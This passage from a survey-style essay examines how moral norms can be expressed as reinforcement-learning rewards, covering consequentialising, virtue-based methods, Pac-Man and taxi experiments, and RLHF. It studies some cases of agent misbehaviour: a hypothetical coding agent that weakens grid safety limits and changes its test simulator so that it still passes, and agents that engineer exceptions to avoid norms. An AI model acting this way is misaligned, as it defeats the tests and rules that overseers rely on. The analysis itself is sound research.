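The courier's own experience of praise and blame is a poor basis for the reward. Sutton and Barto's penalty for being yelled at, for example, does not apply when the courier misbehaves unseen. The reward would need to be based on an estimate of how people would generally react if they knew what the courier had done.

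A reward based on current approval can also be circular, because the couriers trained on it may change the norms they are judged by. According to Leibo and colleagues, one person acting alone cannot change the norms among strangers, but deliberate collective action can. Ten thousand couriers running the same policy are arguably closer to a collective than to one person. If they all cut across lawns until the owners give up complaining, the reward will stop penalising them. Alice could freeze the norms as they stood on the day of training, but then the courier would miss legitimate changes. The theory describes how norms change but doesn't establish who ought to be able to change them. Some norms are also not worth tracking, since appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, as Leibo and colleagues note.

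In 2016, researchers worried that it would be hard to write a reward for a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, because somebody would have to specify all the exceptions. A language model already has the information that phones usually belong to somebody, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This is a good reply to that worry. But a reward applied in later training may not preserve this behaviour, because a model can represent a norm without being disposed to follow it.

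### Can a maximiser follow any moral theory?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that reinforcement learning comes with a moral theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. She compares reward to pleasure, since the agent chooses acts by how much reward they will produce and the utilitarian by how much pleasure. She gives the example of someone who jumps a queue because their own time is worth more to them, although there would be no queues if everyone did this.

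The example fits selfishness better than utilitarianism, since a utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone else. More importantly, a reward does not have to measure pleasure. Alice could give the courier a point for each promise it keeps. Roff herself says that the design of the reward function determines which values it serves.

Philosophers have a general version of this reply, called consequentialising. Consequentialism is the family of theories that judge acts by how good their outcomes are, of which utilitarianism is the best known. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore proposes taking whatever a rival theory treats as relevant to the rightness of acts and treating it as relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. If the rival theory forbids lying, outcomes in which you lie rank lower. He argues that this works for every plausible theory. James Dreier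 calls a similar claim the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. As quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, it holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it "on the deontic status of every act".

Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, rejects the textbook view that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are mutually exclusive. Reconciling deontology with consequentialism requires allowing the ranking of outcomes to differ from person to person. A review of Portmore's book *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this makes room for restrictions on what an agent may do even for the greater good.

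### One promise against two

A common example of such a restriction is that you must not break a promise even to prevent two other broken promises. Suppose the courier has promised to wait at a customer's door until noon. Two other couriers have stalled across town and will miss their promised deliveries unless the first courier leaves now to restart them.

In a variation, the courier made all the promises itself. If it waits until noon, it will be too late to make two deliveries it promised for the afternoon. Many people would still say it should wait, though this version is more controversial.

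Here are three rewards that Alice might use, ignoring discounting. Each takes away one point for a certain kind of event:

| What costs a point | To save two promises by others | To save two later promises of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Any broken promise, whoever made it | Leaves (−1 against −2) | Leaves (−1 against −2) |
| Any promise the courier breaks | Waits (0 against −1) | Leaves (−1 against −2) |
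| Breaking a promise the courier could keep at that moment | Waits (0 against −1) | Waits (0 against −1) |

The top row shows how a utilitarian about promises would count. The middle row makes the ranking relative to the agent. The bottom row also makes it relative to the moment of choice. Once the courier has waited until noon, it can no longer make the afternoon deliveries, so it loses nothing for missing them. In effect, Alice has listed the permitted actions in each state. As long as every state has at least one permitted action, the courier can always finish with 0 and never has a reason to trade one breach for another.

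Discounting would make the middle row unreliable. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, two breaches at least seven steps away count for less than one immediate breach, so whether the courier waits or leaves would depend on the timetable.

The bottom row has a loophole too. A courier could make promises that clash, wait until it can keep only one, and incur no penalty for the others. This is norm avoidance, which means bringing about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. To close the loophole, Alice would have to penalise making clashing promises, and the state would have to record which promises are outstanding. These are problems of specification, and a numerical reward can express the rule itself, which critics often use against consequentialism.

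Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that every moral theory can be recast as a version of consequentialism. He points out that if they all could, consequentialism would have no content, since it would exclude nothing. Starting from a precise definition based on maximising the good, he shows that several sorts of moral theory cannot be recast this way.

Moral dilemmas show why an ethical theory might be hard to express as a numerical reward. Some philosophers hold that someone who has promised to be in two places at noon does wrong whichever they choose. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, so if "right" means optimal, the reward implies that at least one choice is right. Even if Alice gives both choices a reward of −5, at least one will still be optimal. This limits how she can judge the choices more than how she can make the courier behave, since it has to go somewhere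 in any case and she can still require it to apologise afterwards.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the recipe fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. Some of the dispute is about aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three consequentialising projects with different motives, and many objections apply only to some of them. Alice only wants the right verdicts about what the courier does, and a reward can reproduce a Kantian's verdicts without containing the Kantian's reasons for them. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether anyone should restate a theory this way as a separate and more important question than whether they can.

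Even if the recipe succeeded completely, it would not show that rewards are enough, because it produces a ranking, which need not be numerical or break down into steps. Lexicographic priority, for example, is a valid ranking that a numerical score may be unable to represent. Whether a discounted sum of Markov rewards can reproduce a given ranking still depends on the five conditions that Bowling and colleagues identified.

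### Rewarding outcomes alone

Consequentialising treats an act as part of the outcome. Many designers use "outcome" more narrowly and reward an agent for the result, however it came about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such rewards consequentialist and contrast them with deontological objectives, which evaluate actions directly, for instance by training an agent to imitate people.

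One argument is that a fixed reward on outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. In the model behind this argument, the designer has a true reward, and the agent maximises an approximation of it with full knowledge of its environment. A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than what the best policy could achieve without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. Capability matters because a robot with random settings falls over and does little harm, while a highly capable robot with the wrong objective may rearrange the world to satisfy it.

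Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward a safe approximation must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. D grows as the safety threshold rises above the result of maximising an arbitrary reward. Roughly, the designer has to supply a long list of safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

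This minimum depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary reward (including an allowance for its variability) and p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes by assuming that specifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes.

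The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who minds trampled roses probably minds trampled tulips. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but this is plausible only if there are very many unrelated groups.

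Their example of a coding agent is a stronger argument for norms than the bound is. The agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A rule against tampering with safety equipment would forbid both steps without anyone having to foresee the resulting blackout.

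However, rewarding only approved actions gives up an advantage of rewarding outcomes, which is that an agent might find a cure for a disease by a method nobody knows. The distinction between rewarding actions and rewarding outcomes is also not sharp, because Marklund and colleagues allow an outcome to be an entire history of observations, including software logs. If the logs record the tampering, a reward on outcomes can penalise it.

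Two suggested precautions are limiting how hard the agent optimises and updating the reward as it works. A sufficiently restrained agent can provably do better than an ignorant one, even when the designer supplies very little information. The danger therefore comes from giving a fixed reward on outcomes to an agent with nearly unlimited competence.

### Values that resist comparison

Ruth Chang challenges the completeness axiom, which requires any two prospects to be comparable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, group her with Robert Aumann, who argued against the axiom in 1962.

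The usual argument is that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a courier has ten spare minutes and could either keep a lonely customer company or clear snow from a neighbour's path. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it better. But if the courier could also put salt on one more step, clearing the path still wouldn't seem better than keeping the customer company, so the two options were never equal. If a reward function gives both options 5 points, however, the extra step raises clearing the path to 5.1, and the courier has to choose it.

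One reply is that we may just be unsure which option is better, which is different from there being no answer. Another is that incomparability exists but does little harm. With finitely many options, Alice can always find numbers that respect every definite comparison, and a courier that maximises them will never choose something definitely worse than an available alternative. The only error is that it will rank some options that are incomparable.

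This seems right for a single choice. A problem arises when the norm is meant to leave the choice open, because a trivial bonus would produce the same choice in every case. If ten thousand couriers all salt steps and none visits lonely customers, no individual decision was wrong, but the designer has settled a question she had no grounds to settle.

### Habits and character

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules are brittle in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single numerical reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to game it. They would rather judge an agent by its dispositions, such as whether it stays honest when incentives change to favor lying.

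To measure a disposition, they score every action from 0 to 1 for a virtue such as honesty and average the scores over the agent's behaviour. They then change the incentives, the partners or the setting and measure again. Retention is the new average divided by the old one. If the virtue is respect for property, the courier with a garden penalty of 5 scores 1 before the roadworks and 0 during them, so its retention is 0.

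This test is sensible because it catches a weakness that the usual training score would miss. But a courier trained with a penalty of 11 would pass with full retention until the road grew beyond 13 steps. Testers therefore cannot distinguish good character from a large penalty unless they keep raising the temptation. The retention ratio can also mislead, because a courier that tells the truth 20% of the time before and after the change scores higher than one that drops from 100% to 90%.

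Ghasemi and Crowley recommend several ways to develop dispositions, including learning from imperfect role models and keeping a separate reward for each virtue. In a third method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, the designer describes a virtuous pattern of behaviour and the agent maximises

expected return − λ × (distance from the virtuous pattern)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The distance depends on the probabilities with which the agent acts, so this method, like other regularised ones, can favour a fair coin toss between two patients. The agent still maximises one number, however.

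They also imagine an orchestrator that chooses between or blends a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one, within fixed rules. Blending is risky because two good policies can average out to a bad one. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large cheese and two small ones that lie on opposite sides of its path. Averaging the best route past one small cheese with the best route past the other could send the rat straight down the middle, where it misses both.

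Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether all such methods eventually reduce ethical guidance back to a single reward, and suggest that if they do, the limitation may be structural. Their own trait score averages numbers attached to actions, so a designer could use it as a reward, which weakens the case against numbers themselves. This does not affect their criticism of designers who test agents only under the incentives used in training.

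### Reward as a statement and as a training signal

These arguments mostly treat a reward function as a statement of what an agent should do. Abel and Ho apply a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Rewards are the syntax of a goal, and a preference among policies is its semantics. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. If Alice doubles every number in the courier's reward function, the ranking of policies stays the same, so a garden penalty of 5 does not measure how wrong trespassing is.

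Different rewards can have the same meaning, in that they make the same policies best. Suppose Alice adds +1 whenever the courier steps off the lawn, to encourage it to leave. The courier could now collect points forever by stepping on and off. If she also subtracts 1 whenever it steps on, the two cancel and the best route is the same as before. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged if they are differences in a "potential", a number attached to each state. This guarantee is a drawback for expressing norms, because if the best route crosses the lawn without the extra rewards, it will still cross the lawn with them.

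Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to read rewards as statements of goals. In many training methods, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's neural network, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The agent's eventual goals depend on what its network was responding to when it acted. On this view, a trained agent will not generally value reward for its own sake, just as people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible, even though evolution selected for reproduction.

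Defenders of the view add that proofs of convergence to an optimal policy assume far more exploration than is practical for real agents, since a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. One argument against the view is that a language model is trained on text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning might strengthen thoughts about obtaining them, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

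The two accounts agree about an agent that computes the optimal policy exactly, because its behaviour then follows from the ranking that the reward expresses. They can disagree about a trained network. Suppose every garden in the courier's training had a fence, and the penalty for entering was large enough to keep the courier out. The courier might learn to stay out of gardens or only to avoid fences, and it would receive the same reward in training either way. If it later walks across an unfenced lawn because it learned only to avoid fences, the reward function still expressed the norm correctly.

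## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a simulation, an experimenter can easily test whether a courier has learned to avoid gardens or only fences by removing a fence and watching where the courier goes. The experimenter usually chooses the norm as well as the world, so these experiments can show whether one way of encoding a norm works in one world, but not whether people would want that norm.

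### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food while ghosts give chase. Eating a power pellet briefly scares the ghosts, and Pac-Man can then eat them. In the version researchers use, each piece of food earns 10 points, eating a ghost earns 200, winning earns 500 and getting caught loses 500. In 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues added a norm against eating ghosts. This norm is a useful test because an agent that only maximizes points has a strong incentive to break it.

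"Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration" describes a Pac-Man agent trained to avoid eating ghosts without a hand-written penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning was used to infer a reward function from examples of play that followed this norm. The agent had two policies, one for scoring points and one for behaving as in the examples. A contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks one of a few options to suit the situation, chose between them as the game went on.

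Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) object in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* that this method may not optimise both aims jointly. Suppose the courier has one policy that heads for the shortcut and another that keeps to the road. If it switches to the second policy only at the garden gate, it has to walk back. A courier that had learned both aims together would have taken the road from the start. Glazier and colleagues also point out that designers cannot extract the norm from the system and use it in another world.

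Their own method infers the penalties directly. It starts with the known reward for the task and looks for the extra penalties on places, actions or features that best explain the demonstrated routes. In their grid worlds, a straight move subtracts 4 points, reaching the goal adds 10, and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. A random move replaces the intended one a tenth of the time. The method performed about as well as earlier ones, which handled only absolute bans in worlds without random moves. It can also attach a penalty to a feature, such as the colour of a square, so the penalty can carry over to a new grid.

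When an agent learns a norm from examples, nobody has to write the norm down, but the examples can be ambiguous. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* criticises a related system because it cannot distinguish norms from convenient habits. People who take a lift to the tenth floor when they could use the stairs would appear obliged to take the lift. A learner can also miss a real norm. If the road is always quicker than cutting through the garden, a courier's routes provide no evidence of a ban on trespassing.

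### A theorem prover that assigns penalties

A penalty for eating ghosts is easy to write by hand, but many legal rules depend on definitions and exceptions. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Applying this rule requires specifying that turning right counts as proceeding and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

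Neufeld used a logic program, called a normative supervisor, to work out when to apply a penalty. For Pac-Man, it had these rules:

1. Pac-Man must be benevolent.
2. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
3. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

The supervisor translates the rules and the current state into a logic that can handle exceptions. A theorem prover then checks whether the rules forbid the agent's action. If they do, the agent loses 1 point in a second reward, separate from the game score.

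Neufeld combined the two rewards in two ways. One agent maximised a weighted sum, while the other considered only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chose among them by game score.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, since the same policies minimise violations whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. The designer therefore doesn't have to find the right penalty for the agent that puts the norm first. For the agent that uses a weighted sum, someone still has to choose a penalty and a weight whose product outweighs the 200 points for eating a ghost. A penalty of 1 with a weight of 300 has the same effect as a penalty of 300 with a weight of 1.

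The first test used a grid of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. In some tests, the supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during play. The two ways of combining the rewards produced identical results, so they share a row here:

| Rewards used in training | Supervisor blocks moves? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
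|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Game score and norm | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Game score | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Game score and norm | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The second reward reduced the number of ghosts eaten by five-sixths but did not eliminate the behaviour. The last row suggests that the agent was at fault, not the reward. When the supervisor blocked forbidden moves, the same agent ate almost no ghosts and scored no worse, so a better policy existed and the agent had not found it. (The one remaining ghost was an accident, in which Pac-Man ran into it just as he ate the power pellet.)

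Blocking moves worked badly when the agent had no ethical training. It had learned to play a game in which it could eat ghosts, and it won fewer than half its games once that was blocked.

Neufeld also tested a permission by adding a rule that explicitly allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. The trained agents then ate the same number of blue ghosts per game as the agent with no norm (0.851). This is how a permission should work, since it removes the penalty without adding a bonus.

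### A larger maze

A second set of tests used a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange ghost, and the norm protected both. This maze had too many states for the agent to learn about each one separately, so the agent estimated the value of a move from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step.

Without the norm, the agent ate about 1.67 ghosts per game and scored 1,546 on average. With the weighted sum, it ate 0.03 and scored 1,228. The difference is close to the 327 points that the uneaten ghosts were worth, so following the norm had little other effect on its score. Some violations may have been unavoidable, because Pac-Man can get trapped between two scared ghosts and have to eat one.

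In the larger maze, the agent that put the norm strictly first never left its starting position, where it had no chance of violating the norm. Strict priority had produced the same behaviour as the weighted sum in the small grid, but here it had a practical drawback, because no number of points could justify even a small risk.

Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. At first, the agent still avoided both. The supervisor had applied the new rule correctly, but the agent's features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. These features could not express the norm, so no change to the penalty would have helped. After Neufeld added a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

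This supervisor also has trouble with duties that arise after a breach. Suppose the courier must take the road but, if it crosses the garden, must stay on the gravel path. The first rule forbids both ways of crossing the garden, and the logic treats that prohibition as final. Walking on the gravel therefore incurs the same penalty of 1 as walking on the flowerbeds, so the courier has no ethical reason to prefer the gravel. Neufeld suggests that graded penalties might suit such cases.

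Neufeld and colleagues later turned to restraining bolts, a technique from safe reinforcement learning. A restraining bolt is a separate component that checks the history of a run against formulas in temporal logic and adds to the agent's reward accordingly. Like a reward machine, it can record whether a breach has occurred. The ordered restraining bolts described earlier are a later version of this approach.

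Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, also generate rewards from explicit norms, but they state the norms without mentioning any particular world. A norm for shops might require a buyer to pay with cash. The designer then specifies which robot is the buyer and which of its behaviours counts as paying. A program checks whether each run fulfils the norm, violates it or does neither, and sets the reward to match. Tomic and colleagues present their experiments as proofs of concept. In one, a learned policy works in a different setting. If the approach holds up, designers could reuse a norm in different settings, but someone would still have to match it to each setting correctly.

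Noothigattu's team and Neufeld both used Pac-Man. This overlap is unusual, since the survey by Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams rarely share test problems. The number of ghosts eaten is still hard to compare across studies. Neufeld alone used two mazes, with different sizes, numbers of ghosts and learning methods, and strict priority worked in one but failed in the other.

### Choosing the numbers

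Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their ethical embedding theorem in the public civility game, in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. A norm forbids throwing rubbish at the other agent, and using the bin earns praise. The agent learned to use the bin once the ethical reward had enough weight. The game is small enough for an algorithm to calculate the minimum weight needed, but most designers have to guess it.

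Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, tested an alternative to guessing. They took mathematical models that specialists already use and turned the outputs into rewards. Their agent was a drone on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with three possible jobs:

- **Disaster relief.** The drone should fly over the areas most in need of aid. The model predicts deaths, people affected and economic damage from each area's size, population and economic output.
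- **Wildlife.** The drone should cross a game reserve without disturbing the animals. The model describes how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other.
- **Healthcare.** The drone should bring a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The model estimates the chance of survival after t minutes as 0.549 × t^(−0.584), which is about 55% after one minute and 14% after ten.

For each job, a programmer wrote five reward functions by hand, adjusting the numbers after each attempt. One function gave 10 points for flying over a disaster hotspot and 100 for reaching the destination. Rigley and colleagues tested these five functions and the model-based one in five grids per job, for 90 runs in total.

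The model-based reward worked most clearly with wildlife, where the drone disturbed no animals in any of the five grids. Drones with hand-written rewards often disturbed animals, even though they lost points for it. In disaster relief, the model-based drone relieved more total damage than the drones with hand-written rewards did on average in four of the five grids, although the best of them sometimes beat it. In healthcare, it only matched the drone with the best hand-written reward. A penalty of 1 for every step worked just as well, because the drone only had to take the shortest route.

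These comparisons favour the models in two ways. A designer who tries five reward functions would normally keep the best, so the average of all five is a weak baseline. In the disaster and healthcare cases, the same formula was used as both the reward and the measure of success, so a drone trained on it unsurprisingly tends to score well.

Rigley and colleagues still chose some of the numbers themselves. They set the reward for reaching the destination at 50, and they multiplied the predictions for deaths, people affected and economic damage together because they assumed the three were equally important. They also subtracted a constant from the reward for every step, to stop the drone from circling over valuable areas. This penalised long routes, so the disaster drone was not maximising the total damage relieved, one of the measures used to judge it.

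Both kinds of reward in this experiment were ordinary Markov rewards, so the results concern misspecification. They support the modest conclusion that specialist knowledge helps when a programmer's intuition is poor. For example, few programmers can predict how scaring off some antelope will affect the lions.

### Moral theories on different scales

Combining moral theories is harder than combining predictions, because the theories have no common unit. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pushes a bystander in front of it. A utilitarian reward might give −1 for each death, so pushing scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. A reward based on duty might give −1 for pushing and 0 for doing nothing.

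If the designer finds both theories equally plausible and adds the scores, pushing gets −2 and standing by gets −5, so the agent pushes. But the second theory only ranks the actions, so the size of its penalty for pushing has no moral meaning. If that penalty were −10, the totals would be −11 and −5, and the agent would stand by.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used simple grid versions of the trolley problem to test how an agent could act when it is uncertain which ethical theory is right. One method gives each theory a limited amount of voting power to use across the agent's decisions. Another rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by a similar amount, then adds them. Ecoffet and Lehman found that dividing influence between theories could prevent some of the extreme behaviour that would result from following one theory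 alone.

Rescaling solves the problem of units but can hide how much is at stake. In the trolley example, it gives both theories the same difference in score between pushing and doing nothing, so the agent follows whichever theory the designer finds more plausible. If this is the agent's only decision, saving five hundred people would carry no more weight than saving five. With many decisions, the rescaled scores can still show that one matters more than another. The designer also has to decide how much influence each theory starts with, and no experiment can settle that choice.

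### A taxi with two advisers

People can also disagree about when a single norm applies. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, programs that represent different stakeholders argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. The running example is an autonomous taxi advised by a taxi company and the police.

Suppose the taxi stops on a road where stopping is forbidden. A component called the judge then works through three steps:

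1. It collects the arguments that apply. The company's program argues that taxis are exempt from the ban. The police program argues that there is no exemption when there is parking nearby.
2. It works out which arguments survive. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the judge accepts it. That argument defeats the exemption for taxis, which leaves the ban in force.
3. It compares the ban with what the taxi did. The taxi has stopped, so the judge returns −1.

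If there were no parking nearby, the exemption would stand and the judge would return 0. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the conflict, the judge uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders. The taxi uses the judge only during training, so the stakeholders can keep their arguments private once the taxi is on the road. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the programs to find out which norms had applied.

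The taxi learns two values for each action, the expected task reward and the expected number of violations, with each violation counted as −1. The thesis gives made-up figures for a taxi near a waiting customer, in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h and with parking nearby:

| Action | Task value | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | +60 | 0 |
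| Drive at 70 km/h | +80 | −1 |

The taxi first discards the actions with more violations than necessary, which leaves 30 and 50 km/h. It then chooses the one with the higher task value and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. A weighted sum would produce the same choice with any weight above 40. But if stopping on the road were worth 200, the weight would have to be above 140, whereas the two-step rule would not need to change.

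A second version of the rule adds a tolerance, as in lexicographic reinforcement learning, so the taxi can accept slightly more expected violations to get a higher task value.

In the experiments, the taxi moved on a 10-by-10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. It had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without speeding, driving on the pavement or stopping illegally on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi with the strict rule committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without violations. It lost the other two points because its state did not show exactly when morning ended.

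In another grid, the taxi could save time by crossing one square of pavement. It avoided the pavement under the strict rule but took the shortcut when one violation was allowed. In another version of the experiment, an operator sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to obey.

These results show that a taxi can learn norms with exceptions from the judge's verdicts. Both versions of the taxi used the same judge and the same pair of values, so the results do not show that the method is better than an ordinary penalty. In a world this small, a well-chosen penalty might have produced the same routes.

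### Waiting for an exception

One version of the taxi world removed the penalty for time passing while the taxi was empty. The rules allowed speeding when the taxi was running late, defined as having a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger, then sped to the building. It scored 140.5 points, the maximum possible, and the judge recorded no violations.

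The taxi lost half a point less per step by driving fast than by driving slowly. The score is consistent with a trip of nine steps, so the trick gained the taxi about 4.5 points. This small gain was enough to make the trick worthwhile because waiting carried no penalty and the exception removed the ban entirely.

The thesis calls this norm avoidance. It compares the taxi to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed outside. Another example comes from a later Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues, in which Pac-Man may eat ghosts in self-defence when he is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so he has an incentive to move next to orange ghosts.

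Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The thesis distinguishes them because an agent that avoids a norm still completes its task. In the taxi's case, at least, a misspecified rule caused the avoidance. The exception was meant for taxis that were late through no fault of their own, but the rule depended only on the time of day and the passenger. If the state recorded whether the taxi had delayed itself on purpose, the reward could differ between the two cases.

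To recognise avoidance, the thesis proposes a test of responsibility. An agent is responsible for suspending a norm if it could have chosen another action that made the suspension less likely. The agent remembers this for the rest of the run. Three methods use the test, and each ranks its aims in strict order:

- **Lex** minimises violations first. It then minimises departures from norms that the agent itself suspended, and finally it maximises reward.
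- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to follow even suspended norms where it can.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses an agent that suspended a norm while properly pursuing another goal.

The thesis compares these methods with plain reward maximisation in six small worlds without randomness. In two of them, a car's road is blocked, which suspends the ban on driving on the pavement. The car may use the pavement if there is no other route, but should take the longer legal route in the world that has one.

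In two more worlds, an electricity user may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. It should not take less just so that it can buy, but the thesis holds that it may buy if it took less because it was sharing with its neighbours.

The last two involve a tram that may speed only when it is late. In one, the tram could wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed, although it could have arrived legally by leaving on time. In the other, waiting is useful because the stop is very busy, but the tram should make up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding.

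| Method | Worlds with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | 6 of 6 |

Lex fails when the blocked car has a legal detour. The car did not cause the blockage, so Lex doesn't count driving on the pavement against the car. Lex-C corrects this but still stops the generous electricity user from buying. According to the thesis, some people may prefer that result, in which case Lex-C gets all six right.

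The perfect score is limited evidence for the methods, because they use almost the same information that defines the six worlds and so were likely to do well on them. The worlds come from combining the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent suspended the norm, whether a legal route exists, and whether the agent has a second goal. The written definition of avoidance also seems to contain a slip, since it requires an agent to have two excuses at once, while either one is enough in the six worlds.

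A harder problem is that the test of responsibility doesn't take motives into account. Someone who gets a dog for company before a lockdown counts as responsible under the test when they later go out for walks, because getting the dog made the exception more likely to apply. They can be excused under Lex-O, but only if the designer has listed owning a dog as one of the person's goals.

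## Experiments with language models

Nobody can write down a reward for every reply a language model might give, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on people's judgements and use its output as the reward.

The agent's state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The state therefore contains the history, which removes one of the obstacles described in the theorems. For example, if a model may address a customer formally or informally but must not switch halfway, the conversation shows which form it used first, so a reward can penalise the switch. The hospital robot needed extra memory for this kind of norm, but a language model would need it only for norms that depend on earlier conversations.

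### From comparisons to a number

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with comparisons. Suppose Alice's courier company has a chat assistant, and a customer complains that the robot trampled her flowers. Annotators see two possible replies, A and B, and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula connects their choices to a reward r:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

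If replies A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that annotators choose each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they choose A 73% of the time, and if A's reward is higher by 3, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. In a common design, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and reply into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into one number, the reward.

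The formula that predicts which of two replies annotators will prefer uses only the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing. No natural zero therefore separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. If both replies reveal a customer's address, annotators will still choose one, perhaps for its style, and the reward model then learns about style but not that both replies broke the norm.

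The developer then trains the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With the usual measure of distance, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions, which suits permissions. A prohibition, however, is never complete. Suppose the original model reveals an address in 10% of its replies, β is 1, and revealing one lowers the reward by 3. The best policy still reveals an address about 0.55% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduces this to about 0.03%, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

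Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but calculates each reply's reward from how much training has raised or lowered that reply's probability.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Three people judge the assistant's possible replies to the customer with the trampled flowers. One reply is a formal apology, one is a light-hearted apology, and one just offers compensation.

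| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Formal | Light-hearted | Compensation |
| Ben | Light-hearted | Compensation | Formal |
| Carla | Compensation | Formal | Light-hearted |

Ana and Carla prefer the formal apology to the light-hearted one. Ana and Ben prefer the light-hearted apology to compensation alone, and Ben and Carla prefer compensation alone to the formal apology. A reward that followed these majorities would need

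r(formal) > r(light-hearted) > r(compensation) > r(formal)

which is impossible, since no number is larger than itself. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, and a reward could represent any one of them. The cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, appears only when their votes are combined.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would therefore have to add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, but they add up to zero for any reward function, because each reply's reward is added once and subtracted once. The closest fit gives all three replies the same reward, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

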